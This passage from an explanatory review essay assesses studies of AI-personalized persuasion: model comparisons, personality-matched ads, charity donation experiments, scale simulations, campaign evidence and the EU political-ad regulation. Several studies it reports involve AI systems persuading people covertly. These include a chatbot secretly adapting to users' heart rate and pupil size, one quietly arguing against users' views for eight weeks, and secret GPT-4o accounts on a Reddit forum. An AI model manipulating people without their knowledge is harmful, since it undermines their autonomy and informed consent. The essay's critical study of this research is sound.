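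Individual models differed from the averages. GPT-5 raised the share of people taking its side by 20 percentage points with the plain prompt, but by 11 with the information prompt. GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information prompt, at 13 points instead of 17. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 17 to 20 points and Grok 4 from 10 to 14, though both gains are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Telling a model to supply facts therefore does not reliably make a generic message more persuasive.

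Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with attitude change. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier findings, because a conversation can contain many checkable claims without citing any sources. Urging people to take action had the strongest positive association, while arguing with them had a negative one.

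Asking about a person's situation and responding directly to their points were also associated with larger shifts, which suggests that attention to the individual may matter after all. But the researchers didn't assign these strategies at random, and a model may use them more with people who are already receptive.

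## Why the results differ, and what they mean for microtargeting

*The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (Teeny and Matz, 2026) sorts experiments by the source and type of personal information, the complexity of the personalization and how the message reaches people. According to Kellogg Insight's summary of the review, individualized messages generally do better than generic ones. That overstates the benefit of matching, since GPT-4's tailored political messages had no clear advantage over generic ones in two large studies. The framework also leaves out what the matched message is compared with and what the researchers measure, two choices that explain much of the disagreement between studies.

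### The comparison message

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared personalized, generic and falsely personalized messages in two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans. Each person read six short social media posts for six cancer charities and could keep a ten-cent bonus or share it among the charities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three had one generic post, one that suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one that suited someone different on all four. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a falsely personalized post aimed at young, non-religious, left-leaning women.

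In the first experiment, falsely personalized posts raised the least, and personalized posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, personalized posts raised significantly more than both generic and falsely personalized ones.

| Second experiment | Personalized | Generic | Falsely personalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus given to each post | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
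| Rating of AI-written posts (1 to 7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Rating of human-written posts (1 to 7) | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.44 |

Falsely personalized posts came last for donations in both experiments, but only by 0.1 percentage points in the second. When people rated the AI-written posts, however, they found the personalized and generic versions equally persuasive and rated only the falsely personalized ones lower. As with the liberal and conservative charity ads, a mismatch did harm but a match brought little or no benefit.

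Caffier and colleagues suggest that personalization worked better in the second experiment because the human writers were addressing people like themselves. But that can't explain why the personalized AI-written posts also came closer to a significant lead over the generic ones (p = 0.059, against 0.765 in the first experiment), since the AI-written posts were the same both times. That change may be chance, or it may have to do with all six posts competing for the same ten cents.

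The researchers advise charities to send generic appeals if they doubt their data. The ratings support this advice, because a wrong guess lowered an AI-written post's rating by 0.4 points and a right guess didn't raise it. The donations in the second experiment don't support it, because wrong guesses barely reduced them. Real errors would also usually be milder than the ones tested, since few databases get all four facts about a person wrong.

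### The personal data

Teeny and Matz blamed Hackenburg and Margetts' null result on the use of simple demographic data. Salvi and colleagues' experiment in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* makes that explanation harder to accept. They had 900 Americans argue a randomly assigned side of an issue for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

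GPT-4 was more persuasive with these six facts than without them (P = 0.04). Compared with debates between two people, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher against GPT-4 with the facts and 22% higher against GPT-4 without them, though the 22% difference could be chance. The facts therefore improved GPT-4's odds by about half (1.81 / 1.22 = 1.48). Human debaters who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't.

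This result does support personalization, but it isn't very secure. It rests on about 150 debates of each kind, and the P value is close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. Participants also had to defend a side whether or not they believed in it, and in every condition except personalized GPT-4, they tended to become more attached to that side. Part of the personalized model's effect was to counteract this tendency, which wouldn't arise in someone who simply reads an ad.

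The debate format may explain why a small amount of personal information was enough to help. The prompt limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Its writing style was much the same with and without personal data, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that the data changed which issues it raised. When there is room for only one argument, it helps to know which one suits the listener. In the UK conversations, where Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of only 0.43 points, the models could cover many arguments and adjust to replies. This difference would reconcile the two results, although neither study varied length and personal data together.

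Salvi and colleagues expect personality traits and moral values to work better than demographics. They may be right, but none of these experiments compared the two by giving a model personality scores for some readers and demographics for others. That comparison is needed to address Teeny and Matz's objection.

### How the model writes

A prompt that names a personality trait can also change what an ad says about the product. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) shows how this could hide a matching effect. The researchers had GPT-4 write messages in Chinese about smartwatches and flu vaccination for people high or low in Openness or Conscientiousness. In their first experiment, 189 people in China compared the high and low versions on persuasiveness, attitude and intention. Matching worked only for the vaccine messages tailored to Conscientiousness.

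The smartwatch ads suggest why the results differ. The ad for people low in Openness promised "one-tap access to health data, calls, and payments". The ad for people high in Openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and an extension of the wearer's individuality, but said little about what the watch did. A reader high in Openness who wanted to monitor their health could easily prefer the plainer ad, whatever they thought of its style.

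For the second experiment, with 219 new participants, the researchers told GPT-4 to mention health monitoring, calls and mobile payment in every version. The ad for open people now described paying at a café "with a flick of the wrist", while the other said mobile payment made everyday shopping effortless. Matching effects appeared in nearly all conditions, with a Cohen's d of 0.32 to 0.45 where they were significant. In a third experiment, on products and causes from bottled water to disaster relief, they appeared in 16 of 18 comparisons. At least one of these was for Agreeableness, on which matching had failed in all three of the 2024 studies that tested it. That message asked for donations, which fits Matz and colleagues' suspicion that their ads had neglected altruism.

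Constraining the ads' content probably helped, but the evidence is less direct than it looks. Xu and colleagues compared results from separate groups of participants instead of randomly assigning people to free or constrained ads. In the new smartwatch prompt, they also told GPT-4 to avoid flashy language, so the list of features wasn't the only change. For Conscientiousness and vaccination, the one combination that had worked from the start, the effect size (d) fell from about 0.7 to at most 0.45.

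Xu and colleagues compared matched messages only with mismatched ones, so their results can't show whether a matched ad beats a generic ad with the same content. Some of their other results favour sending everybody the same version. For a music festival, participants on average preferred the ad written for extraverts, by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations from the midpoint of the scale. Even if Extraversion had the largest matching effect in that experiment (0.68), a rough calculation suggests that the more introverted half of participants would still have preferred the extraverts' ad on average. The researchers attribute the overall preference to shared expectations of how a festival ad should sound, and found that such preferences were often stronger than the matching effects.

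### Ratings, changed views and money

Xu and colleagues asked about attitudes and intentions only by having people choose between two messages, so they didn't measure whether anyone's view changed. Ratings, views and spending can diverge even within one experiment. In the donation studies, the correlation between a post's rating and the money it received was only 0.34 in the first and 0.38 in the second. Personalized AI-written posts received more in donations than generic ones, a difference that narrowly missed being statistically significant, yet people rated the two equally persuasive.

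Another example is *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a study of hidden adaptation. Its 24 participants talked to GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual-reality headset that could measure their heart rate and pupil size. In each of four conversations, the chatbot argued against an opinion the participant held. In two of them, it received the measurements and was told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

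Secret sensing raised the chatbot's persuasiveness rating from 2.33 to 3.75 out of 7. Ratings fell after the disclosure, and the advantage from sensing shrank to 0.33 points. But the shift in people's opinions showed no corresponding drop. Across all the conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it used sensing.

If this is right, people who learn that a system is adapting to them may think less of its arguments and still be persuaded by them. But the evidence is thin. The disclosure always came before the third conversation, so the researchers can't separate its effect from the effect of order, and 24 people are too few to rule out a drop in attitude change. The study also looked at bodily signals during a conversation, not matching to personality. It is relevant here mainly because a rating can change a lot even when the opinion it supposedly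 reflects hasn't changed.

### What 2,490 people per 100,000 means

Simchon and colleagues provide the most quoted estimate of what matching could do at scale. They had ChatGPT rewrite real political ads from Facebook, with one version of each for people high in Openness and one for people low in it. They then used software to score each version's appeal to open people and kept the ten pairs with the largest differences in score. About 800 people in the UK rated one ad from each pair from 1 to 5 and completed an Openness questionnaire, so the researchers could calculate the distance between each reader's Openness and the ad's score in standard deviations.

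The rating fell by 0.03 for each additional standard deviation of distance, which was statistically significant but very small. The drop was 0.01 and not quite significant with GPT-3's versions, and 0.07 to 0.08 with unedited Facebook ads. Matching therefore had a weaker effect when it relied on a language model's rewrites than when it relied on existing differences among human-written ads.

The researchers then simulated 100,000 responses to estimate how many more ratings would rise above 3, the midpoint of the scale, if the ads matched people better. Going from a typical match to a perfect one added 2,490 such ratings, and going from the worst match to the best added 11,405. The researchers call these people "persuaded" and point out that elections are often decided by fractions of a percentage point.

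But in this simulation, someone counts as persuaded if their rating of an ad crosses the midpoint, even if it only rises from 2.99 to 3.01. That person may have already agreed with the ad, or may find it very slightly more convincing without changing their view of the issue, let alone their vote. The figure of 2,490 may also be too high for ChatGPT's ads. If ratings follow a bell curve around the midpoint with a standard deviation of one point, a rise of 0.03 would move about 1,200 people per 100,000 across it. Converting either figure into votes would require knowing how many people notice the ad, how many change their minds, how long the change lasts and how many of them vote differently, none of which the study measured.

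### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects can matter when a message reaches millions of people, but this is true only if people pay attention to the message. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. He randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

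Eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single openly persuasive conversation. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts amounted to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. The experiment didn't test personality matching, but people can also ignore a matched ad.

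In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for signs of persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it by Republicans. Yet polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, 1.7% replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three in every thousand people contacted.

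The chatbot figures are more useful evidence than the election result. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have done worse without the ads. AI-generated ads also aren't necessarily personalized, so the election result is little evidence about whether matching works. Tadepalli's broader argument is that participants in experiments have agreed to pay attention, whereas campaigns struggle to get people's attention.

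The experiments in which AI models beat elite debaters ended with a test of real behaviour, raising money for Save the Children. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the donations were fractions of a pound. But Linch also describes a success outside the laboratory, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of users. This fits the argument about attention, because people on that forum had come for a debate.

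Getting people's attention also accounts for most of the cost of persuading them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. In the UK experiments, personalization made conversations about 5% more persuasive. That gain would save a campaign roughly $2 to $4 per persuaded voter, before paying for any personal data. This could be worthwhile for a large campaign that already has the data, but it wouldn't transform an election.

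### Labels and oversight

Even a small advantage raises the question of who should control these methods. Matz and colleagues favoured oversight of advertisers and platforms over reliance on labels, because neither disclosure they tested clearly weakened the matching effect. Their experiment was too small to show that labels don't work, and Wei and colleagues' results, which also suggest this, are just as tentative.

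Simchon and colleagues think warnings would be more useful. They propose software that compares an ad with the user's personality and alerts the user when the fit is suspiciously close. They cite evidence that ads lose much of their effect when people learn that an advertiser has used their data in ways they find unacceptable, and that people get better at spotting targeted ads after learning about their own personality. The software would need a personality profile of every user, which is itself a risk. They also accept that awareness isn't enough while platforms have so much more information than their users.

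Teeny and Matz's review raises wider concerns, including narrower choices, isolation and misinformation tailored to each person's preferences. Teeny told Kellogg Insight that governments have been reluctant to restrict generative AI for fear of slowing innovation, and that expecting technology companies to put protection ahead of profit is "a pretty tall order". He expects independent apps to warn people about tailored content instead.

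The European Union has gone further for political advertising. Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, allows advertisers to target online political ads with personal data only if they collected it directly from people who explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. It forbids profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion, ethnicity or health, and targeting people who are at least a year below voting age. Political ads must also carry a label that identifies the sponsor and discloses any targeting. Personality traits aren't on the list of sensitive data, so a party could in principle still match ads to the Extraversion of people who had consented. It couldn't match ads to their political ideology, as Matz and colleagues did with some of their climate speeches. The regulation doesn't cover ordinary commercial ads for phones or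 holidays. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising on their platforms in the EU.
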